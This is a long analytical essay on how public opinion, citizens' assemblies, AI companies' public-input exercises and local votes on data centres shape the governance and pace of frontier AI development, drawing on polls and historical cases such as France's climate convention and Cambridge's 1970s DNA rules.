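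This reply shows that the United States isn't simply ruled by the rich against everyone else's wishes, but not that the middle class has much influence. A group that opposes a change counts as winning whenever the change doesn't pass, so it can win often without influencing legislators. Suppose the rich favour half of the 185 changes, the middle class favours the other half, and 30% of each half pass. Each side wins half the time, even if legislators ignore them both. The rich would win 53% of the time if 33% of the changes they favoured passed and 27% of those the middle class favoured did. Gilens also found, in *Affluence and Influence* (2012), that when the two groups' support differed by more than ten points, policy followed the preferences of the affluent and was almost unrelated to those of the middle class.

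The disagreement over whether policy follows the affluent may matter less for AI than it first appears. Navigator found that even the heaviest users and biggest fans of AI want more regulation, so the affluent probably do too. Opinions differ more on competing with China. Half of Americans with a bachelor's degree told Pew that US leadership in AI is extremely or very important, compared with 39% of those without one, and education is a rough guide to income. If Gilens and Page are right, that gap would make Congress somewhat more reluctant than the average voter to slow development.

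Neither paper measures the preferences of people like Marc Andreessen, whose wealth is far above the 90th percentile. The interest-group result is probably more relevant to AI. Gilens and Page compare the number of groups on each side, and AI policy debates have organised groups and large donors on both sides. A proposal with some powerful supporters has a better chance than one that every organised interest opposes.

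### Where opinion on AI gets stuck

Voters who want stricter rules don't know which party to reward. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll the same month gave Republicans a small advantage. A party with no clear lead on an issue has less to gain from campaigning on it.

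Many people also doubt that a government could regulate AI well. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to use it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Democrats, who want more regulation, have become more doubtful than Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Navigator found that people most trust experts who are independent of both government and industry. This helps proposals that rely on outside evaluators, although a government would still have to give those evaluators their powers.

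Agreement on regulation also hides disagreement about its content. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But Fox News reports that the same voters split 51% to 49% over whether to coordinate with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. A treaty with China would raise this same disagreement. Research by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found majorities for American advancement in AI, for regulation and for cooperation with other countries, so legislators can act on one of these preferences and neglect the others.

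"Regulation" can mean many things, so a legislator can satisfy public demand for it with a law that doesn't restrict the training of frontier models. Rules to protect children from chatbots are popular and easy to explain. At the event Mills covered, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said he understood starting with children but that time was too short to go issue by issue. He wants a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before release. Mamo, at the same event, admitted that policymakers didn't yet have good answers to workers' fears about jobs.

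Even when the public clearly demands a law, its supporters have to wait for a chance to pass it. Congress enacts fewer than 2% of the bills its members introduce, and many ideas become law only as part of a large budget or defence bill. Party leaders decide what goes into those bills, and they can easily leave out an issue that decided 1% of votes.

### Whether governments will still need their citizens

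The research above assumes that politicians will keep needing the public about as much as they do now. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) question this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because institutions can't run without them. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If governments could rely on AI for most of this, they might still hold elections but have less and less reason to care about the results.

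The public could lose its influence over policy without any AI seizing power. Companies would replace workers because AI was cheaper, and governments would automate their own offices to keep up with rivals. AI profits would replace wages as a source of taxes. Businesses could use their growing share of income to shape laws and public debate, which would make further automation harder to resist. Strikes would have no force against employers who needed no workers, and protesters would lose a traditional protection because automated police couldn't refuse an order to fire on them.

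The change in tax revenue could be very large. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in 2025, while corporate income tax supplied about a tenth. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the possible result the "intelligence curse," by analogy with the "resource curse," in which governments that depend on oil money neglect their people.

The evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If AI affects politics the way oil does, established democracies may have less to fear than the theory suggests.

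Pensioners are another problem for the argument. Most of them don't work, and armies don't need them, yet politicians in rich democracies are careful not to anger them, because they vote in large numbers. Legal rights can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that courts and police still consist of people who would resist if a government cancelled an election. Whether voting rights would last in a society that needs almost nobody's work is still untested.

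People might also see the danger and use the power they still have to tax AI profits and pay everyone a share, require human control of the police and army, or monitor officials more closely with AI. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure human influence and strengthen it before it declines, but they doubt a country can easily do this alone if its rivals gain by automating faster. The argument is much more speculative than the polling, and it concerns a degree of automation that hasn't happened. But if it is even partly right, waiting for AI to become a top issue is risky, because mass unemployment would make voters care more about AI just as governments came to need them less.

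## How public deliberation on technology works and fails

Opinion polls record people's views on AI after a few seconds' thought. Some governments and companies have instead given small groups of citizens the time and information to reach a considered view. Supporters hope these views will be wiser than poll results and harder for officials to ignore.

### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is a group of citizens, drawn by lot, who study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. The larger ones are usually called citizens' assemblies. Landemore reported in F&D that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had found close to 600 examples by 2020.

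Organisers invite a large random sample of people, then draw members from those who volunteer so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households, about 1,700 people volunteered, and 110 got places. People who worry about the climate are more likely to volunteer, so the organisers also matched the group to the public by level of concern.

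Members then receive briefing papers, ideally ones that experts with opposing views have checked for balance. They question experts and campaigners, and discuss what they heard in small groups with a facilitator, who stops anyone from dominating. Finally, they draft recommendations and vote on them. The government or company that commissioned the work publishes a response, which should give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. The process usually takes several weekends, and members often receive a fee.

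### Too early, then too late

David Collingridge described the basic problem of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was leaded petrol. Carmakers had designed engines around it before the evidence of harm built up, so removing the lead meant changing the cars as well as the fuel.

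Most public participation in AI projects happens after developers have made the main design decisions, according to research cited by Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) in *Participatory AI*. They think training the largest models costs too much for any community process to influence it, so they concentrate on how people adapt finished models.

A full citizens' assembly may be too slow for AI. France's climate convention first met in October 2019, and the resulting law passed 22 months later, in August 2021. That is longer than the whole race in Gan's model, which takes 18 months.

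Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. A 60-day wait fits this advice because Congress could repeal it, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that a citizens' assembly could agree in advance what officials may do in an emergency, when there would be no time to consult anyone.

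### Thirty-seven thousand questionnaires

In 2003 the British government was deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified crops commercially. It spent £500,000 on a six-week national debate called "GM Nation?". Anyone could attend one of about 675 meetings or fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 people returned the questionnaire. Of these, 86% were unhappy with the idea of eating genetically modified food, and 93% thought that profit drove the technology more than the public interest did.

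The people who took part weren't typical of the public. Independent evaluators surveyed 1,363 people soon afterwards and found that 36% opposed genetically modified food and 13% supported it, while most of the rest had no firm view. Self-selection can easily produce a wide gap between participants and the public. If opponents were ten times as likely as everyone else to return a questionnaire, 36% of the public would account for 85% of the questionnaires, regardless of how many were returned.

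The organisers had expected this problem, so they also recruited 77 people who had taken no part in the controversy. These people met twice, two weeks apart, and read about the subject in between. Their views showed that the open debate had exaggerated real opposition. They saw more possible benefits than the activists did, especially in medicine, but they too grew more worried about the risks as they learned more.

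The debate also took place when the decision was already under way. Field trials had been running for years, and approvals depended partly on the European Union, which was then restricting the crops. The government published its scientific review three days after the debate closed and released the trial results in October, so participants had to debate the crops without seeing either. In March 2004 ministers agreed in principle to allow one variety of maize. Its developer, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks and blamed the conditions ministers had attached. Opponents got most of what they wanted, but the debate may have contributed little to that outcome.

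In May 2026, California's governor launched Engaged California statewide, an exercise on AI that any resident could join. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. These priorities resemble those in national polls, so self-selection may not have distorted their general direction. But the state says only that the recommendations will help guide policy.

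### Comments from people who never wrote them

An open consultation is also easy to flood with fake comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, received more than 22 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for campaigns against net neutrality that produced 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people. A 19-year-old student who supported net neutrality had produced another 7.7 million with software that invented names. Most of the fake comments came from templates, so analysts could spot the repetition.

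Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model called GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments on the federal website. People whom Weiss asked to tell the generated comments from human ones did no better than chance. He then withdrew the generated comments.

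In June 2025 the agency that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the agency had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through a platform that uses AI to help write comments. Staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written one. Nobody has shown that the comments changed a vote, but officials can no longer infer much about public opinion from the number of comments they receive.

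A lottery protects a mini-public from this, because 20,000 emails can't add a member to a group of 100. The exercise that Landemore proposes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) would have weaker protection. She wants AI companies to use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. Organisers would have to check that the respondents were real and then rely on AI to summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models appeared more secular or individualist than any society in the surveys. A model like that could distort a summary even if nobody interfered. She would therefore follow the chatbot survey with live online discussion and then, if there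 is time, with citizens' assemblies in every country.

### What became of France's 149 proposals

Landemore cites France's climate convention as evidence that the means to run citizens' assemblies exist. The convention worked well until its members had finished and the government had to act on their proposals. President Macron set it up after the yellow vest protests, and 150 citizens chosen by lot met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. Their task was to find fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. They made 149, and he rejected three almost immediately, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends.

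In spring 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted roughly 15 of the 149 proposals from France's Citizens' Convention for Climate as adopted unchanged, 55 as weakened and 79 as dropped. The government said it was carrying out about 100, at least in part. The totals differ mainly because people disagree about how much of a proposal must be kept for it to count as adopted. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, which ended flights on only three routes. The convention also wanted a tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kg, but the government started it at 1,800 kg. When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

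Macron's promise had no legal force, and ministers and industries could reopen each proposal after the members had gone home. In *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*, the political scientist Daniel Berliner argues that politicians ignore ordinary people for reasons much deeper than a lack of information, so helping them hear more voices will often achieve little. The French case fits this argument, since the government had 149 detailed proposals telling it what the members wanted.

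Ireland's assemblies have had more effect, partly because the Irish constitution can change only by referendum. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed. But in 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on the family and care that had grown out of another assembly. A referendum can stop politicians from quietly dropping a recommendation, but the recommendation then needs the support of voters who didn't take part in the assembly.

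### When a company chooses the question

The leading AI developers have all tried some form of public input. In 2022 Meta held a Community Forum in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. It held two more in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people, on how chatbots should behave. Meta chose the subjects and decided what to do with the answers. No published account seems to link a specific change in one of its models to the forums. Landemore is still urging the company to make them permanent.

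In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Applicants had to choose from OpenAI's list of policy questions, and the grants covered only how models behave. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that OpenAI recognised other matters, such as economic impact, might also benefit from democratic oversight. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team found guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that had more than 72% support among Democrats, among independents and among Republicans. But some teams found that people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and many found that opinions changed often, even from day to day.

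OpenAI then formed a team to use public input in its models. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports about 80% agreement. That figure is hard to interpret because an AI model decided which answers best fitted the Model Spec, and OpenAI had trained that model on data about human preferences. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't go back to the participants to check that the changes matched what they meant. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, says it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

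In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that the resulting list of principles overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. Abiri says this could just as well be called 50% divergence, but a principle that appears on only one list doesn't necessarily conflict with anything on the other. A research model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tests.

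One of the public's principles reached a deployed model. In January 2026, however, Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution for its Claude models that doesn't mention the experiment. A small internal team wrote it, with comments from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic also told *TIME* that it wouldn't necessarily train models for the US military on the same document. So even a constitution written entirely by the public might not have covered the use of AI in war.

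None of these exercises covered whether the company should build a more capable model, or how soon. Both are questions about acceptable risk, and people outside the company have an obvious claim to be heard on them. Sam Altman said in an interview that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

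### Grading the companies' exercises

Ovadya and colleagues grade such exercises on the Democracy Levels, from 0 to 5, by how much power over a particular decision an organisation has given up.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the organisation, which sets the question and interprets the answer |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect as written, unless the organisation changes or vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
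| 3 | Produces a binding decision, as long as it is feasible and answers the question set |
| 4 | Produces binding decisions, and starts automatically when a set event occurs, such as a new model release |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's exercise between levels 0 and 1. It would have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set out beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles. OpenAI's 2025 exercise belongs at level 1, because OpenAI chose the prompts, turned the rankings into proposals and decided which to adopt. OpenAI's exercise probably changed company policy more than Anthropic's, so exercises at similar levels can have different effects.

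The framework also covers whether a process is good enough to deserve more power, for example whether participants are representative, well informed and able to deliberate. OpenAI's participants had to read English and judged each answer without weighing one principle against another, so binding the company to their rankings would have been a mistake. Anthropic's participants could at least propose principles in their own words, though they voted on statements and didn't discuss them face to face.

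A high level doesn't guarantee that the public has much influence. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but its members are not a representative sample of any population. An AI company could also let citizens make binding rules about a chatbot's tone but keep every decision about training for itself.

### Assemblies on AI in 2025 and 2026

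No citizens' assembly on AI seems to have had binding effect. In November 2025, two Swiss universities brought together 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland, who made 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The universities had no power to carry out the proposals. From April to June 2026, the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia held an assembly on how AI could help older people live independently. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* reports that the members presented their recommendations to the president of the state parliament. Neither group could have restricted a frontier developer, since no leading one is based in either country.

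An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI in an interim report that SCL summarises. It repeated the recommendation in June 2026, when Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was still urging the government to act. In Britain, petitioners asked for an assembly whose recommendations the government would have to enact. Their petition closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament, short of the 10,000 needed for a government response.

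The most ambitious proposal, from Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, is for a global assembly independent of companies and governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter would rather share the stag but will settle for a hare if the others seem likely to leave. On this view, companies and countries would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same, and that trust requires inspection and a witness they all believe.

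This resembles the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. An assembly might help there by making a slowdown look fair to people in both the United States and China. But it couldn't carry out inspections, and if companies or governments thought the danger was small enough to make racing worthwhile, better assurance wouldn't stop them. A global assembly would also have even less power than the French one, which at least had a president's promise. Landemore compares the authority of its conclusions to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments face some consequences for ignoring it.

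### Cambridge, 1976–77

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which transfers genes from one organism to another. Some biologists feared that the research could create dangerous microbes. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a longtime opponent of Harvard, held public hearings. In July the city council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments. It later extended the halt, and Harvard and MIT complied.

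The city manager appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them did this kind of research. They heard more than 75 hours of evidence from scientists on both sides, including at a mock trial. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the new federal guidelines, with some stricter local rules. The council adopted these recommendations the following month in the first such law in the United States. Laboratories had to test their organisms for resistance to antibiotics and include a community representative on their safety committees. A permanent city committee oversaw the laboratories, and the most hazardous class of experiments remained forbidden.

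The worst fears turned out to be wrong, and federal officials began relaxing their guidelines in 1978. Cambridge's rules didn't drive the biotechnology industry away. Biogen opened there in 1982, and the city is now one of the world's main centres for the field.

Cambridge avoided Collingridge's dilemma by pausing the experiments for about seven months while the board learned about them. The board also had a manageable question, whether to allow a certain class of experiments and on what conditions, and its answers were specific enough to be written directly into law. Above all, the council had the legal power to act and wanted to use it. The board's members weren't chosen by lottery, so a lottery isn't essential for influence, though it would have made the board harder to accuse of bias.

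The process also began with a political fight. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that democracy can moderate struggles for power but can't replace them with disinterested discussion. That fits Cambridge, because Harvard would have had little reason to wait for a citizens' board if the mayor hadn't first threatened its laboratory.

Cambridge succeeded by the test of the 60-day wait. Its rules bound two leading institutions, changed what they did and stayed in force even though laboratories elsewhere didn't have to follow them. AI would be harder to govern this way because a developer can train a model wherever it can get enough chips, whereas Harvard and MIT couldn't easily move their biologists out of the city.

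### Whether citizens can judge technical risk

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, thinks that more public participation is the wrong aim. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections:

- The decisions in question don't need broad public participation to be legitimate.
- Participation duplicates the work of institutions that already govern AI.
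- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own.
- It is morally short-sighted, so it can create new oversights and moral problems.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that led people to demand it.

He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

The objection about duplication is fairly strong for AI in hiring or lending, where regulators and courts already have authority. It is weaker for frontier development, since no American agency has to approve a training run. The objection about cost applies more to consulting millions of people than to paying 100 people for a few weekends. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) accepts that democratisation may have drawbacks but argues that eight common objections to it rest on misconceptions.

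Ordinary people may also misjudge risk. In research that the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity or technology caused, while other people also considered dread and unfamiliarity. If Makarin and colleagues are even roughly right about the lives lost when countries turned away from nuclear power, this kind of mistake can lead to many deaths.

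In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore's main defence of citizens is that a large and varied group can be wiser than its individual members. Part of her argument rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 99 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each with a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, more often than a single expert who is right 80% of the time. But if each person has a 45% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 16% of the time. The theorem therefore supports her argument only if people are more likely to be right than wrong. Members of an assembly also read the same briefing papers, so their mistakes aren't independent, and a biased briefing could mislead most of them.

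Good information can change what people want. In the late 1990s, Texas electricity companies held a series of weekend discussions with randomly chosen customers. The share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Texas regulators took account of the results, and the state later became the country's largest producer of wind power, though federal subsidies and strong winds also contributed a lot. The shift in opinion shows that people respond to evidence, but not that they reach the right answer. The 77 recruits in Britain also learned a good deal, and became more worried about crops that most scientists considered safe to eat.

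Citizens can deliberate about AI without settling every technical question. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, think the details of a model's architecture are usually too specialised for the public to decide, but that people can have reasonable preferences about the properties the architecture affects, such as bias, environmental impact and how easy the model's behaviour is to explain. An essay published by Publix adds questions that need even less technical knowledge, including who funds the research and who decides what counts as progress.

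Separating facts from values is harder when the experts disagree. Slovic's experts could count deaths from cars and X-rays, but there is no record of disasters from superintelligence, and many of the people who know most about frontier models have a financial interest in them. An assembly couldn't calculate the hazard better than the experts can, but it could question them about why their estimates differ, much as a jury hears rival expert witnesses. It could then decide how much risk the public should accept while the experts still disagree.

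## Local votes and permits for data centres

Cambridge could make Harvard wait because the laboratory was inside the city limits. A developer can copy a trained AI model anywhere, but the chips that trained it are in a data centre that has neighbours and needs land, electricity and water. Public bodies help decide whether it gets them, so a town with no authority over AI can still refuse to host the data centres that AI depends on.

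### Five approvals

Builders measure data centres by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), would supply roughly 800,000 American homes, and the largest AI campuses will draw several times that. A large project usually needs five things.

| What the project needs | Who decides | How residents can stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the land | Town council or county board | Speak at hearings, force a referendum, sue, vote members out |
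| A grid connection | Utility and grid operator, under regulators | Object to regulators, press the state to pause connections |
| An air permit for generators or gas turbines | Environmental agency | Comment, demand a hearing, appeal |
| Water supply and discharge | Water utility, environmental agency | Press the utility to refuse, oppose the discharge permit |
| Tax relief, in many cases | Council or state legislature | Campaign against it |

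A refusal to rezone land usually ends a project at that site, whereas losing a tax break only makes the project more expensive. Delays can also end a project, because loans, equipment orders and customer contracts are tied to set dates. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for a complex of up to 37 data centres, which officials had approved 20 months earlier, because the county hadn't advertised its hearings properly.

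Local governments can't easily use these powers to target particular uses of AI. A zoning board can't tell whether a data centre will be used to train a frontier model, answer chatbot questions or stream films, and the same building may be used for all three. The US Supreme Court also requires that any land or money a government demands in return for a building permit relate to the harm the project would do. A town would struggle to justify asking for safety tests on the models, though it can ask for quieter fans.

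### The votes of 3 November 2026

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures restricting data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures voted against data centres. Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures.

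Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes covered in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centres into its city charter. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre of up to 1.4 GW, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres.

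Some of the measures are weaker than a ban. Janesville, Wisconsin, voted on whether the city must get voters' approval before allowing any development above $450 million on part of a former General Motors site. A developer has proposed an $8 billion, 800 MW campus there, according to Ballotpedia. The measure lets residents block such a project, but they could also approve it. The recall in Piqua doesn't by itself cancel Meta's project.

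*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door.

The evidence on how data centres affect electricity bills is mixed. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, attributed $9.3 billion of costs in a single auction to data centres. But a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew fastest, because more customers shared the cost of the existing grid. Data centres can raise or lower a household's bill, depending on how much new equipment they require and who pays for it.

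### From town moratoria to state freezes

Local governments passed 173 moratoria on new data centres in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). Most moratoria are temporary. For the 37 moratoria covered in *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag*, officials cited zoning most often, followed by community opposition and the effect on water and energy.

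State governments then began to pursue limits too. The Week's *Data center ban* (2026) reports that in July New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on building large AI data centres. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, though the ban would have affected less than 5 MW of planned capacity. In October, Oregon paused new air and water-discharge permits for data centres until July 2027.

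The most important state is Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit in August of the projects waiting to connect to the grid. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits, but Inside Climate News reported in October that the state had continued to issue some permits. Abbott then lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until the legislature passes new rules on water, electricity, air and property rights.

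The legislature meets from 12 January to 31 May 2027. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) estimate that the freeze would last about eight months if it ended with the session, and close to a year if it continued until new rules took effect. Hinojosa would exempt projects already under construction, according to an analyst quoted in *得州数据中心审批冻结一延再延，华尔街机构警告* ("Texas data centre freeze extended again, Wall Street warns"), a 2026 article by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. That exemption would probably protect Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400 MW site intended mostly for Anthropic.

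### How much capacity opponents have stopped

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, from January to March, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. It blocked or delayed another 45, worth $68 billion, in the next three months, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). From July to September, opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments refused seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. The July to September total comes from a different tracker and leaves out delays, so the lower figure doesn't show that opposition weakened during the year.

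Dollars are also a poor measure of lost compute. The Janesville campus would cost $10 million per megawatt, but a campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, planned for OpenAI and Oracle, would cost about $4 million. At those prices, $64 billion could buy 6 to 15 GW. Many announced projects would never have opened anyway. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data centre construction, found that developers had asked American utilities for more than a terawatt (1,000 GW), which exceeds the country's peak demand. It considers most of those requests highly speculative.

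SemiAnalysis also checked each project in areas with local moratoria and found that only 2.3 GW of the about 21 GW planned there was likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That figure leaves out the Texas freeze. Many projects already had the approval they needed, or wouldn't need it until the moratorium had expired. *Resolved*, a guide for debaters, points out that developers can also expand existing campuses, which a ban on new sites wouldn't prevent.

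Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports a more pessimistic estimate that up to half of that year's capacity could be delayed. SemiAnalysis had already rejected a similar claim in June, partly because satellite images showed the two largest cloud companies alone building more capacity than the claim implied for the whole country. The firm has publicly tied its reputation to rapid construction, but the satellite images are better evidence than press releases.

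### What this does to the pace of AI

Suppose the whole 2.3 GW was due in 2027, when SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW to come online in the United States. About 6% of the year's new capacity would then be missing. Gan's model, in which compute doubles every six months, offers a way to convert this into time. A developer whose compute falls short by a share *x* is behind by

6 × log₂(1/(1 − *x*)) months,

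which is about 16 days when *x* is 6%. That is an upper limit for the average developer, because it also has older data centres that the moratoria don't affect.

The Texas freeze could have a larger effect. Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the 62.2 GW that Barkin and colleagues expect the country to add in 2028, and builders haven't started on most of that capacity. If the freeze delayed half of the state's projects by eight months, and their original opening dates were spread evenly over the year, two-thirds of the delayed projects would slip into 2029. The table also shows the result if developers replace half of the missing capacity elsewhere on time.

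| Case | Missing capacity | Longest delay for the average developer | If half moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local moratoria, 2027 | 2.3 GW (6%) | 16 days | 8 days |
| Texas: half of projects delayed 8 months, 2028 | 6.2 GW (10%) | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Texas: all projects delayed 12 months, 2028 | 18.7 GW (30%) | 3 months | 6 weeks |

The last row is a worst case, since some projects are exempt and others have slack in their schedules. The middle row is close to the earlier example, in which a 60-day wait delayed progress by 12 to 30 days. But a developer short of capacity could move chips from serving customers to research. It would lose sales but protect its next model from delay. Moving chips would not get around a wait before using a new model for research.

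Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count 60 GW of data centre capacity under construction and expect the world to add more than 50 GW in 2027. They think memory and processor chips could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. If so, refusing permits for a few data centres would do little to slow AI, because there wouldn't be enough chips to fill them.

### Where refused projects go, and what companies offer

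There is little direct evidence that refused projects move. *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* ("Panic over a US data centre slowdown called a misjudgement", 2026), 虎嗅's Chinese summary of SemiAnalysis's work, reports that leading operators are building in places with friendlier policies. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* also claims that the money moves elsewhere, but Iceotope sells cooling equipment and gains if construction continues. Nobody seems to publish a count of refused American projects that move to new sites, at home or abroad. Moving would also take time, because each new site needs its own grid connection and permits.

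Generating power on site lets a developer avoid waiting for a grid connection, but gas turbines need air permits. Elon Musk's xAI started running turbines in Memphis before it had a permit, and local groups fought the company over the pollution. In Texas, the September freeze also stopped on-site power, because it covered the environmental regulator's permits.

Companies have also made concessions. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to cover the cost of serving its data centres, to replenish more water than they use and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. Anthropic promised in February to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need. Barkin and colleagues report that some developers now offer credits towards household bills, and that Amazon and Google have begun to drop the secrecy agreements they used to make with local officials. Martin (2026)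 reports in *Texas Used to Be ‘the Best Place’ to Build Data Centers* that developers in the state now have to seek a community's permission, which the industry had largely managed without.

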